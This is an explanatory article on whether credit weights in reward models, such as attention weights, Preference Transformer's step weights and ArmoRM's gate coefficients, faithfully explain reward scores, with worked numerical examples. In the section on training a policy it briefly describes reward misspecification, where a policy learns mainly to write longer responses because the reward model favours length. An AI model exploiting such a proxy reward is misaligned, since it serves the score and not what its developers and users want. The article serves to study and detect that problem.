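# Testing whether credit weights in reward models are faithful explanations

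## What reward models are and what a faithful explanation of one would be

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a text or a record of behaviour and returns a score. A higher score means the model predicts that people will like that text or behaviour more. Developers fit reward models to human comparisons, then use the scores to train other systems, usually the language models behind chatbots. Some reward models also contain or produce credit weights, which are numbers attached to a time step, a word or a named quality such as politeness. People read each weight as that part's share in the score. Whether the weights accurately reflect what drives the score is an empirical question that is hard to settle.

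Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some newer reward models write out a judgement in words, but models that return a single number remain the standard in RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). A single number comes with no reasons, which is why people look for credit weights in these models.

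### Comparisons, scores and margins

Reward models are trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example in which someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response advises a polite acknowledgement and includes a short sample letter that begins with an apology. The other says to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. A human judge prefers the polite response, and the dataset records that choice but not the reason for it.

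To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

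Here σ is the logistic function and r is the reward model's score. Zeng and colleagues also derive the formula by imagining a noisy judge who perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

The preference margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. If the polite response scores 2.0 and the curt one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers the polite response is σ(1.5), about 82 percent. Training reduces −log σ(margin), which is about 0.20 here but would be about 1.70 if the model had scored the curt response 1.5 higher than the polite one. In the usual design that Lambert describes, the scorer is a language model with one small extra layer that converts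 the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

Only the difference between the two scores, the margin, matters. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the margin at 1.5, so human comparisons alone can't determine a unique reward function, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. An explanation of a reward model is therefore better grounded when it explains a margin than when it explains a single score. The margin is also a better measure than the probability, because the logistic function flattens at its ends. If cutting a phrase lowers the margin by 1.2, the probability falls from 82 to 57 percent when the margin starts at 1.5, but only from 99.8 to 99.2 percent when it starts at 6, even though the phrase contributed the same amount to the score.

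The same formula applies to behaviour, such as two clips of a robot moving. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which the model gives each time step a reward and each clip's total replaces r_A or r_B.

### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the system that developers train with the scores. Training raises the policy's expected reward, minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. The penalty is scaled by a coefficient β. Zeng and colleagues give the optimal solution, in which the policy's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

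Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(margin/β). If the reference model was equally likely to produce the polite and the curt response, β is 0.5 and the margin is 1.5, the trained policy will favour the polite one by about 20 to 1. If 0.9 of that margin came from the polite response being longer, length accounts for a factor of 6 in the odds and everything else for a factor of 3.3. The policy would then have learned mostly to write longer responses, even though the reward model would still appear to predict correctly every human comparison it was trained on.

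That would be reward misspecification, a mismatch between what a reward model rewards and what its makers or users want rewarded. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and lists length bias among the known problems with RLHF. Credit weights that correctly attributed the score to length would reveal the problem before anyone trained a policy, while weights that attributed it to the apology would hide it.

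### Attention, and why its weights look like an explanation

Many credit weights come from attention, the central operation of the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this neural-network design in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention step, each position computes three new vectors, called the query, key and value, from its current one. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a label that a search can match, and the value holds the content that a match passes on.

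The layer computes the dot product of one position's query with every key, which measures how well the two vectors line up. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, to keep the numbers moderate. The softmax function then raises e to each number and divides each result by their total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to one. The layer's output for that position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

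With three positions and scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Such weights are appealing as explanations because they look like percentages of responsibility, there is one for each token, and the model computes them anyway. They can also be shown as a heat map over the text. Vaswani and colleagues mention, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

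But a position's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so the weight alone doesn't measure it. If the values in the example are the single numbers 0.1, −2 and 1, the three positions add 0.07, −0.49 and 0.09 to the output. The position with two thirds of the attention contributes least, and the one with the largest effect lowers the output, which a positive weight can't show. The problem also occurs in real models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found many cases where a model became more confident in its answer after they removed the image regions with the most attention.

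Attention weights are harder to interpret in a model with many layers. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers with eight attention heads each, so it produces 48 sets of weights for every position, and anyone using them as an explanation has to choose among them or average them. After the first layer, the vector at the seventh position includes information from other words, so weight on that position is no longer weight on the seventh word alone. Each vector also bypasses the attention step through a direct connection that the weights don't cover. None of this proves that attention weights mislead in a given reward model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of importance across a range of language tasks and concluded that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. The models they studied were not reward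 models, so the weights still need to be tested in each reward model.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how plausible an explanation is, meaning how well it convinces people, from how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's own reasoning process. Researchers had often conflated the two. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A printout of every parameter in a model would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers instead asked people which words mattered to *them* and presented the answers as an explanation of the model, everyone would find it plausible, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

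Agreement with human intuition can't establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they wouldn't need one. They also rule out using human-supplied correct answers to test faithfulness, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes just as well as its successes.

Usefulness is also a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

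Reward models are trained to predict human judgements, but a model can predict them accurately without using human reasons, so weights that match those reasons may still be unfaithful. In the email pair, the preferred response is polite, but it is also much longer and contains a sample letter. A model that rewards courtesy and one that rewards length would rank the pair the same way. A heat map that highlights the apology would look plausible for both models but would be faithful only for the one that rewards courtesy. Accuracy on human comparisons can't distinguish the two models unless the data include pairs in which the more courteous response is not the longer one.

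An explanation that looks absurd can still be faithful. When all the weight falls on "the" and "a", for example, Lyu and colleagues note that the explanation may be false, or the model may really rely on those words. The second possibility is of interest to anyone looking for reward misspecification, and a reviewer who discards weights because they look silly will miss it.

A related mistake is to conclude that a model uses some information because the model contains it. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical features, such as tense, that were irrelevant to the task. A reward model's internal state may well encode whether a response is polite without the score depending on politeness.

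Some credit weights are part of the reward model and help compute its score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even these need testing, because the claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be verified like any other. They also expect that a determined critic could find a counterexample to almost any explanation method, so they want faithfulness graded by model, by task and by region of the input. For a reward model, a sensible result would therefore state how closely the weights track the effects on the margin for a particular set of prompts.

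### Three claims about the same weights

People who publish credit weights may be claiming that the weights show what drives the reward model, that they show what drove the human judges, or that they help train a policy. These claims are easy to conflate. Kim and colleagues, whose Preference Transformer learns a weight for each time step, refer both to "importance weights" in the model's formula and to events "critical to the human decision", and the same paper reports better-trained robots.

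Each claim needs its own evidence. To learn what drives the reward model, one has to change part of the input or part of the model and measure how the preference margin changes. This measurement does not use human opinions about the text.

To find out what drove the human judges, a researcher could edit the response or the video clip and collect new comparisons, or track the judges' eyes as they watch. The reward model's behaviour is only indirect evidence, because using it means assuming that the model has learned the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts.

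To test whether the weights help in training, researchers can train one policy with them and another without them, or with uniform or shuffled weights, and keep everything else the same. Attention Based Credit, for instance, spreads a response's single score over its tokens by attention weight. A policy might well learn faster from it because many small rewards are easier to learn from than one at the end. Uniform weights could bring some of the same gain, so faster learning would not be evidence that the attention weights are faithful.

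One claim can also be false while the other is true. Weights may be faithful to a reward model that has learned its judges' preferences incorrectly, and an auditor would want those weights most. Faithfulness concerns only the claim about the reward model, which is the subject here.

### Important compared with what

Even a narrow claim about the reward model is incomplete unless we specify the alternative response it is comparing against. This is clearest with a rubric, a checklist on which a grader scores each response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. If accuracy has weight 0.7 and tone 0.3, and two responses are both fully accurate but only one has a good tone, their rewards differ by 0.3, all of it due to tone. If either were compared with a response that had its facts wrong, accuracy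 would decide which scored higher, even though the rubric's weights are the same.

The alternative is harder to pin down with free text, because a neural network has no setting for "this phrase is absent" and the tester has to feed in something instead. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that whatever stands in for a missing input is also a possible input. A black pixel can mean "no information here", or it can be part of a photograph of a black cat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how this distorts attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. If black is the stand-in, the attribution mixes up "important to the model" with "not black".

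The same problem also arises outside language models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies attribution methods to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable toy model of convection, and varies the reference state. When the reference is the long-run average, an attribution explains why the forecast from today's state differs from the forecast from an average state. A variable can then seem important merely because it is far from its average.

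The polite email from earlier scores 2.0. In this invented example, deleting the apology lowers the score to 1.4, replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length lowers it to 1.8, and replacing it with "I was busy" lowers it to 0.2. The apology is therefore worth 0.6, 0.2 or 1.8, depending on the comparison, and all three figures are correct. The gap between 0.6 and 0.2 suggests that part of the drop after deletion came from making the email shorter.

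*Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that this choice underlies 26 explanation methods. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they then observe, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature. Two tests of the same credit weights can differ on any of these points without either being wrong. Some researchers combine several ways of removing a feature. Liu and colleagues cut tokens out, blocked attention to them, or replaced them with a blank marker, and averaged the results. Averaging makes a finding less dependent on the quirks of one method, but the average does not exactly measure the effect of any of the three.

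## Weights that help compute the reward

Testing a credit weight starts with writing down the formula that contains it, because its place in the formula limits what it can explain. Preference Transformer gives a weight to each time step of a robot's behaviour. ArmoRM, a reward model for text, gives a weight to each of 19 named qualities. In both models the weights are multipliers in the formula for the score, so the model certainly uses them, but the meaning of a large weight is much less clear.

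### How Preference Transformer computes a score

Kim and colleagues built Preference Transformer to predict which of two clips of a simulated robot a person will prefer. Each clip, or segment, lasts three seconds and contains 100 time steps, each recording the robot's state and action. Most earlier models computed a reward from each step alone and added the rewards with equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge clips this way, because an early event can affect how people see a later one, and a few striking moments can determine which clip they prefer.

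A causal transformer first turns the segment into one vector x_t for each time step t. "Causal" means that x_t can depend only on steps 1 to t. A final attention layer, called the preference attention layer, then computes a query q_t, a key k_t and a value from each x_t. The value is a single number, rather than a vector as in an ordinary transformer, and the model treats it as the step's reward r_t.

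Each step i then produces its own weighted average of all the rewards in the segment:

z_i = Σ_t a_it r_t, where the weights a_it are the softmax over t of q_i · k_t.

This layer isn't causal, so the attention from step 5 can fall on step 90. Finally, the model averages the z_i over all H steps of the segment:

score = (1/H) Σ_i z_i = Σ_t w_t r_t, with w_t = (1/H) Σ_i a_it.

w_t is the average attention that step t receives from all the steps in the segment. Suppose a segment has three steps. The attention weights are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) from the first step, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) from the second and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) from the third. Averaging them gives w = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Each step's weights add up to one, so the averages do too. In a real segment of 100 steps, uniform weights would be 0.01 each.

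Training compares the scores of two segments and adjusts the rewards and weights together until the predicted preferences fit the human choices, without using labels for individual steps.

This design avoids some of the usual problems with attention weights. Each value r_t is a number instead of a vector and no further layers follow, so the score is exactly the sum of the terms w_t r_t.

### The published evidence for the weights

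Kim and colleagues plot the rewards and weights for a successful and a failed segment from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot called an ant has to reach a goal in a maze. The weight spikes as the ant turns right towards the goal in the successful segment, and as it flips over in the failed one. The reward instead rises as the ant gets closer to the goal and falls when it flips. They also made videos with a coloured border that brightens when the weight is high, and judged that the weights matched human intent.

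These examples show that the weights vary within a segment and that a high weight can coincide with an event people would notice. They don't show how often that happens. To find out, someone would have to mark the critical events in many segments before looking at the weights, then count the high weights that coincide with an event and those that don't.

The people who judged the weights had also supplied the human comparisons. For AntMaze, they had been instructed in writing to mark down a segment in which the ant falls, so they would expect a spike at a flip. This match makes the weights plausible, but the plots don't show whether the weights are faithful, because they don't measure how the margin would change if the ant had not turned or flipped.

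The same paper reports that robots trained with Preference Transformer's rewards scored an average of 49 on AntMaze, where 100 is expert performance. Robots trained with rewards from a model without memory scored 20, and those trained with rewards from an older type of network with memory scored 24. Both of those models weight all steps equally, but they also use different networks from Preference Transformer to compute the rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

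Good scores on this benchmark may also be weak evidence that the learned rewards are correct. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided D4RL, the collection that includes AntMaze, because earlier work had found that robots can earn high returns there even with incorrect rewards. They compared Preference Transformer's rewards with the true ones on a different task, in which a robot arm closes a box. Preference Transformer's rewards varied more over the segment than a standard model's almost flat rewards, but still differed substantially from the true ones. The researchers call the attention weights difficult to interpret because the model learns only from labels for whole segments.

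This mismatch weakens the argument that a model trained on people's preferences must have found the moments that mattered, though it doesn't make the weights unfaithful.

### A worked example with three steps

If the three-step segment with w = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has rewards r = (0, 0.1, 2), its score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.46. There are several ways to work out how much each step matters.

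| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w_t | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward r_t | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Contribution w_t r_t | 0 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Share of the score | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| Share after adding 10 to every reward | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| Change in score if the step is removed | +0.115 | +0.54 | −0.385 |

Multiplying each weight by its reward attributes 87 percent of the score to step 3. Step 2 looks decisive from the weights alone, but the products seem to give the better answer because they use everything in the formula.

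Adding 10 to every reward, in this segment and in all others, raises every score by exactly 10, because the weights in each segment add up to one. The margins and predicted preferences stay the same. But this segment's score is now 10.46, and step 2 accounts for 58 percent of it. The shares depend on where the zero of the reward scale lies, which human comparisons can't determine.

Removing a step gives an answer that doesn't depend on the zero. Suppose we drop one step, keep the other rewards as they are and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one again. Without step 1 the score is 0.46 / 0.8 = 0.575. Without step 2 it is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and without step 3 it is 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075. In general, the change is

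w_t / (1 − w_t) × (score − r_t),

which stays the same if we add 10 to everything. By this measure step 2 has the largest effect again, but its effect is to *lower* the score, because the model puts a lot of weight on a moment with little reward. A heat map of the weights would highlight step 2 without revealing this.

We could also compare each step with an ordinary step whose reward is b. The step's effect is then w_t (r_t − b). If b is 0.7, the plain average of the three rewards, the effects are −0.14, −0.36 and +0.26. The shift also leaves these effects unchanged, as long as b shifts by the same amount as the rewards.

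So the ranking of the steps depends on what we imagine replacing each one with. The 87 percent comes from comparing step 3 with a step worth zero, which is a poor comparison when the zero is arbitrary. The weight itself has one exact meaning that doesn't depend on a comparison. If r_t rises slightly and everything else stays fixed, the score rises by w_t times as much. An improvement at step 2 would therefore raise the score more than the same improvement elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why the segment got its score.

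### Other weights that fit the same preferences

Adding a constant is the simplest way to change the shares without changing any prediction, but there are others. The reward at the last step can depend on the whole segment, so a flexible enough network could compute the whole score in that one reward. It could use uniform weights of 1/3, set r_1 and r_2 to zero and make r_3 equal to 1.38. The score would still be 0.46, but all of it would come from step 3. If the network did this for every segment, its predictions would stay the same. So preference data don't determine the weights either. The network's design and the details of training determine which solution we get.

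An easy check is to train the model several times from different random starting points and compare the weights on the same segments. If the runs predict the same preferences with different weights, each set could still be faithful to its own network, but it would be a mistake to treat any one set as a finding about the human judges.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, measured the practical effect of this ambiguity in a simpler model that has no weights. The model gives every step a value and adds the values up, so the human labels constrain only a segment's total, and many sets of step values fit the same label. They trained policies for ten simulated robot-arm tasks in two ways. One used each segment's total to set how strongly the policy should imitate that segment, and the other used each step's value to set how strongly it should imitate that step. With 500 comparisons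 and a transformer as the model, the policies succeeded 78 percent of the time with totals and 63 percent with step values.

They also checked how well each policy preserved an expert policy's ranking of the segments. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.22 with totals and 0.05 with step values. A model can rank whole segments usefully while its values for single steps are much less reliable. The gap was this large partly because each segment came from a single policy, good or bad, so quality was fairly steady within it and judging steps separately could add little. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step values to do better when good and bad actions alternate.

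Preference Transformer has more freedom than this model, since both its rewards and its weights can vary. It still averaged a 73.5 percent success rate in the same experiments, compared with 57.3 percent for imitating the data. Its step rewards must therefore contain useful information, even though the preferences don't uniquely determine them.

Some researchers get the weights from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues compare each step of a segment with an expert's demonstration of the task. If d_t is the distance from step t to the most similar step in the demonstration, its weight is

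w_t = e^(−d_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(−d_s/τ).

A small τ concentrates the weight on the steps that look most like the expert's, and a very large τ makes the weights uniform. In tests with 200 comparisons, τ = 0.7 worked best and uniform weights did clearly worse. This is stronger evidence that weighting helps in training, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

These weights also have a known meaning, similarity to a demonstration. But the formula fixes them before the reward model learns anything, so they can't show what the model has learned to reward. They also add up to one, so adding a constant to every reward changes the shares, as in the example above. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that Verma and Metcalf took weights from another source, the attention of a model that predicts how the robot's state will change. A step that helps predict the next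 state may not be one that people care about.

### What the weight on a time step leaves out

Even if we settle on an alternative and measure a step's contribution correctly, we still haven't measured the effect of what happened at that step. The reward r_t is computed from x_t, which can include information from every earlier step. If the ant flips at step 40 and spends the rest of the segment on its back, the flip can lower all the later rewards. Most of the weight could then fall on step 90, even though the flip caused the low score.

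The final attention layer covers the whole segment, so an event at step 90 can also change the weight on an earlier step, such as step 40. To measure the flip's importance, a tester has to change it in the input and rerun the whole model, so that all the rewards and weights can change. The removal figures in the worked example hold the other rewards fixed and leave out these effects.

The reward model uses the weights w_t to score segments, but Kim and colleagues train the policy without them, labelling each step with r_t alone. In the worked example, the plain rewards add up to 2.1, and step 3 supplies 95 percent of that total. Leaving out the weights can reverse the order of two segments. If every step in a second segment had a reward of 0.6, its score would be 0.6 whatever its weights were, so the reward model would rank it above the first segment, which scored 0.46. But its plain rewards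 would add up to only 1.8, so a policy trained to maximise their sum would favour the first segment.

The arbitrary constant also starts to matter here. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any predicted preference, but it makes longer episodes more valuable in tasks where an episode can end early. Before policy training, Kim and colleagues shift and rescale the rewards according to the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, so the developers choose which reward becomes zero for the policy.

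Even the values of r_t used in policy training can differ from those in a plot of a segment. In the plot, the reward at step 3 depends on only the first three steps. During policy training, the model receives the latest 100 steps and returns the reward for the last of them, so the same moment can get a different reward.

The weights do influence the policy indirectly, since they determine how strongly each comparison adjusts each reward while the reward model is learning. But a trained robot's success is mainly evidence about r_t. Kim and colleagues list using the weights in policy training as future work.

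### Weights over named qualities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put weights on qualities instead of time steps in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a reward model whose score people could break down by quality to see, for example, a length bias.

Their model, ArmoRM, builds on an existing reward model with eight billion parameters. A linear layer converts that model's internal state at the end of a response into 19 scores, which Wang and colleagues call objectives. The objectives include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, truthfulness, safety and code readability. The part of the layer that produces one score is often called a head. Wang and colleagues trained the heads on ratings from several datasets, after converting all ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

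A second, small network, called the gate, takes the prompt but not the response and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. This lets the model put a lot of weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more on helpfulness when someone asks for help with mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on pairs of responses labelled with human or machine preferences, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

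Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity, and a gate that can't be negative has no way to correct for this. So before applying the gate, the model subtracts some of the verbosity score from each objective:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verb.

Wang and colleagues chose each λ_i so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback, a large set of rated responses. With g_i as the gate's weight for objective i, the final score is

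R = Σ_i g_i r′_i = Σ_i g_i r_i − (Σ_i g_i λ_i) r_verb.

The second form of the equation is more informative because it shows the actual weight on each original score. The coefficient on verbosity is verbosity's gate weight minus the sum in brackets, so it can be negative even though no gate weight is.

This happens in an example from the ArmoRM model card, where Wang and colleagues give sample code that computes the final coefficients for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". The three largest in absolute value are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity, and 0.079 for instruction following.

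The first of these coefficients is correct, since the model does multiply its code-complexity score by 0.199, even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. But the score's name is doubtful here, because the score comes from a head trained on ratings of answers about programming, and it isn't obvious what it measures in a list of adjectives.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gate improves the model by replacing it with 19 fixed weights, learned from the same data but identical for every prompt. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models, the overall score was 89.0 with the gate and 84.9 without it. Most of the gain came from ordinary conversations where the two responses are hardest to tell apart. Accuracy on these rose from 62.3 to 76.8 percent, while accuracy on easier conversations fell slightly. Varying the weights with the prompt clearly helps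 the model predict preferences, but this comparison doesn't test whether the weights for a particular prompt explain well why one response won.

The changing coefficients can also cause errors in analyses of the model's internals. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for finding which parts of a reward model contribute to its score. In most reward models, the score measures how far the final internal state extends in one fixed direction. ArmoRM has 19 such directions, and the gate mixes them differently for each prompt. The software uses their plain average by default, which Nadaf recommends only for overall analyses. For a single prompt, a tester can get the exact direction by weighting the 19 directions by that prompt's coefficients and adding them up. Attributions along a direction still cannot replace interventions, and Nadaf found that they did not predict the effects of activation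 patching on ArmoRM.

### Why a large gate weight can mean little

The gate depends only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt get the same coefficients. If c_i is the final coefficient for objective i, the difference between the scores of responses A and B is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ_i c_i (r_i(A) − r_i(B)).

Like the rubric weights for accuracy and tone, a coefficient can't explain by itself why A beat B. If two harmless responses differ by 0.01 in safety, a safety coefficient of 0.6 adds only 0.006 to the difference in their rewards. If they differ by 0.6 in helpfulness, a helpfulness coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.06, ten times as much.

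*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reward models that send prompts to specialised sub-networks called experts. Researchers usually work out what an expert does by looking at the examples it receives with a high weight. Those examples show what kind of prompt the expert handles, but not which responses it favours. The paper proposes looking instead at pairs of chosen and rejected responses where the expert's contribution differs most between the two responses.

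Explaining a difference also removes the problem of the arbitrary zero, because a constant added to one objective's score for all responses cancels.

The size of a coefficient also depends on the units of its objective. If we measured safety from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and divided its coefficient by ten, the model would behave the same. Putting all ratings on one scale only partly solves this, because scores with the same range can have very different spreads. If two typical responses differ by 0.3 in helpfulness but only by 0.05 in correctness, equal coefficients give helpfulness six times as much influence.

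Correlated objectives are harder to deal with. ArmoRM's developers deliberately kept some near-duplicates. Helpfulness appears twice, once from human ratings and once from GPT-4 ratings, and correctness in one dataset closely resembles truthfulness in another. Suppose two objectives always give the same score difference between any two responses. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1 would then give the same result as 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3 each. The preference data couldn't determine the split, so a large coefficient on one objective and a small one on the other would be an accident of training, not evidence that the first mattered more. It makes more sense to report the combined contribution of such a group.

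The verbosity correction removes the correlation with length across one dataset, but the final score may still rise or fall with length on other prompts or for a particular mixture of objectives.

The contributions become harder to separate if the gate depends on the behaviour as well as the prompt. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model for robot trajectories in which a gate combines the outputs of several attention-based experts, using weights that depend on the trajectory. Two trajectories can then have different gate weights, so the margin reflects differences in both the experts' outputs and the weights. There is no unique way to divide the margin between the two. Adding a constant to one expert's output can also change the predicted preference, because the constant no longer cancels when the weights differ.

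### Whether the heads measure what their names suggest

An explanation that uses named qualities also depends on the names being right. An informal audit of the released ArmoRM model tested this by measuring how often each head gave the higher score to the response people preferred. A head passed if it did so in at least 65 percent of pairs and the difference was statistically reliable. Only 1 of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. On RewardBench, 17 heads passed, and 18 passed on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate ratings for five qualities.

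The first result is less damning than it looks because hh-rlhf is a poor test of individual qualities. Some of its judges chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one, and the audit combined both kinds of pair. A refusal can be both less harmful and less helpful, and in such pairs an accurate helpfulness head would often disagree with the human choice. The audit's helpfulness head agreed with the human choice in only 43 percent of pairs. Several other heads agreed in 57 to 61 percent, which is better than chance but below the bar.

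The audit's most useful test used pairs from HelpSteer2 that differed a lot in one quality and little in the other four. The verbosity head ranked 95 percent of the verbosity pairs correctly, compared with only 39 percent on hh-rlhf. The complexity head rose from 38 to 86 percent, though on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness head ranked 67 percent of about 200 helpfulness pairs correctly, while heads with other names reached 71 or 72 percent on the same pairs. That lead is only eight to ten pairs, but it is consistent with the audit's finding that many heads' scores are correlated. Across 1,600 responses, the helpfulness and correctness heads had a rank correlation of 0.94.

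HelpSteer2 is a relatively easy test for five of ArmoRM's heads, because it rates the same five qualities as the older HelpSteer dataset, which supplied their training ratings. The audit's names for those five heads match the list that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with the model, but it also discusses heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, which are not on that list. The mismatch doesn't affect the counts of heads that passed, but the audit's claims about particular heads outside those five, including the one it calls safety, may concern the wrong heads.

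The audit tests the labels by comparing each head's output with human judgements. It doesn't test the causal role of the gates, because it never changes a gate weight to see how the final score changes. The verbosity head could measure verbosity perfectly but have a coefficient close to zero for a given prompt, so that verbosity would hardly affect the score through that head. A badly named head could also have the largest coefficient and determine which response scores higher.

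## Weights used to spread a reward over tokens or steps

The weights in Preference Transformer and ArmoRM help compute the score. In reward redistribution, the reward model produces one score for a whole response or trajectory, and a separate rule then splits that score among the tokens or steps. Removing the rule would not change the reward model's scores or preference margins. The weights may therefore be unrelated to what produced the score, and a tester has to find out what quantity each method measures.

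Developers split a response's score over its tokens or steps because a policy can learn more easily from many small rewards than from one at the end. A single score of 2.0 for a 200-token response doesn't show which tokens helped.

### Attention Based Credit

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the weights from the reward model's own attention. Attention Based Credit looks at the last attention layer and reads off how much attention each token gets from the last position in the text, where most reward models compute the score. It averages these numbers over the layer's attention heads and rescales them so that the weights on the response's tokens add up to one. If α_t is the weight of token t and R is the score, the token receives the reward

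r_t = β α_t R, with an extra (1 − β) R for the last token.

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the score is spread out. The method adds almost no computation.

α_t measures where the last layer reads from. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls some scenes disturbing but the story powerful and moving. Much of the credit falls on the final full stop, while important earlier words get almost none. By the last layer, the vector at the full stop can contain a summary of the whole review, so the weight may correctly show where the layer reads from but be useless for finding the words that mattered.

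Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that, because attention weights are positive, every token gets a reward with the same sign as the score, and good and bad passages get the same reward if they get equal attention. The sign can also depend on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If a response scores 0.5 and its apology has 60 percent of the weight, the apology gets a reward of 0.3. Subtracting 1 from every score changes no predicted preference, but this response now scores −0.5, and the apology goes from being its most rewarded part to its most penalised, at −0.3.

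### A guarantee that holds for any weights

Chan and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one. They use a known result about reward shaping, but simple addition gives the same conclusion. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total for a response is

Σ_t r_t = β R Σ_t α_t + (1 − β) R = R,

provided that the weights add up to one. Every response still earns its original score in total, so every policy has the same expected reward as before and the best policy stays the best. This argument also covers β = 1, which Chan and colleagues exclude from their proof.

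The total reward doesn't depend on the individual weights, as long as they sum to 1. Suppose the polite email from earlier, which scores 2.0, consists of a greeting, an apology and a sample letter. Weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 give these parts rewards of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4, while weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give them 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both sets of rewards add up to 2.0, and the same would be true if the weights were random. This guarantee is reassuring for someone training a policy, but it holds for unfaithful weights too, so it isn't evidence that any particular set is faithful.

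The weights can still affect how fast and how reliably training approaches a good policy. To measure this, Chan and colleagues compared Attention Based Credit with a sparse reward, which arrives only at the end, and with a uniform reward, which gives every token an equal share. The total was the same in each case. They report the average reward during training:

| Task | Sparse | Uniform | Attention Based Credit |
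|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped on the film reviews, where the reward came from a sentiment classifier. On summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. On dialogue, uniform rewards achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement over the sparse reward, so most of that gain didn't require identifying the important tokens. When the researchers forced the policy to write longer reviews, training stayed stable with uniform rewards but often failed with the sparse reward.

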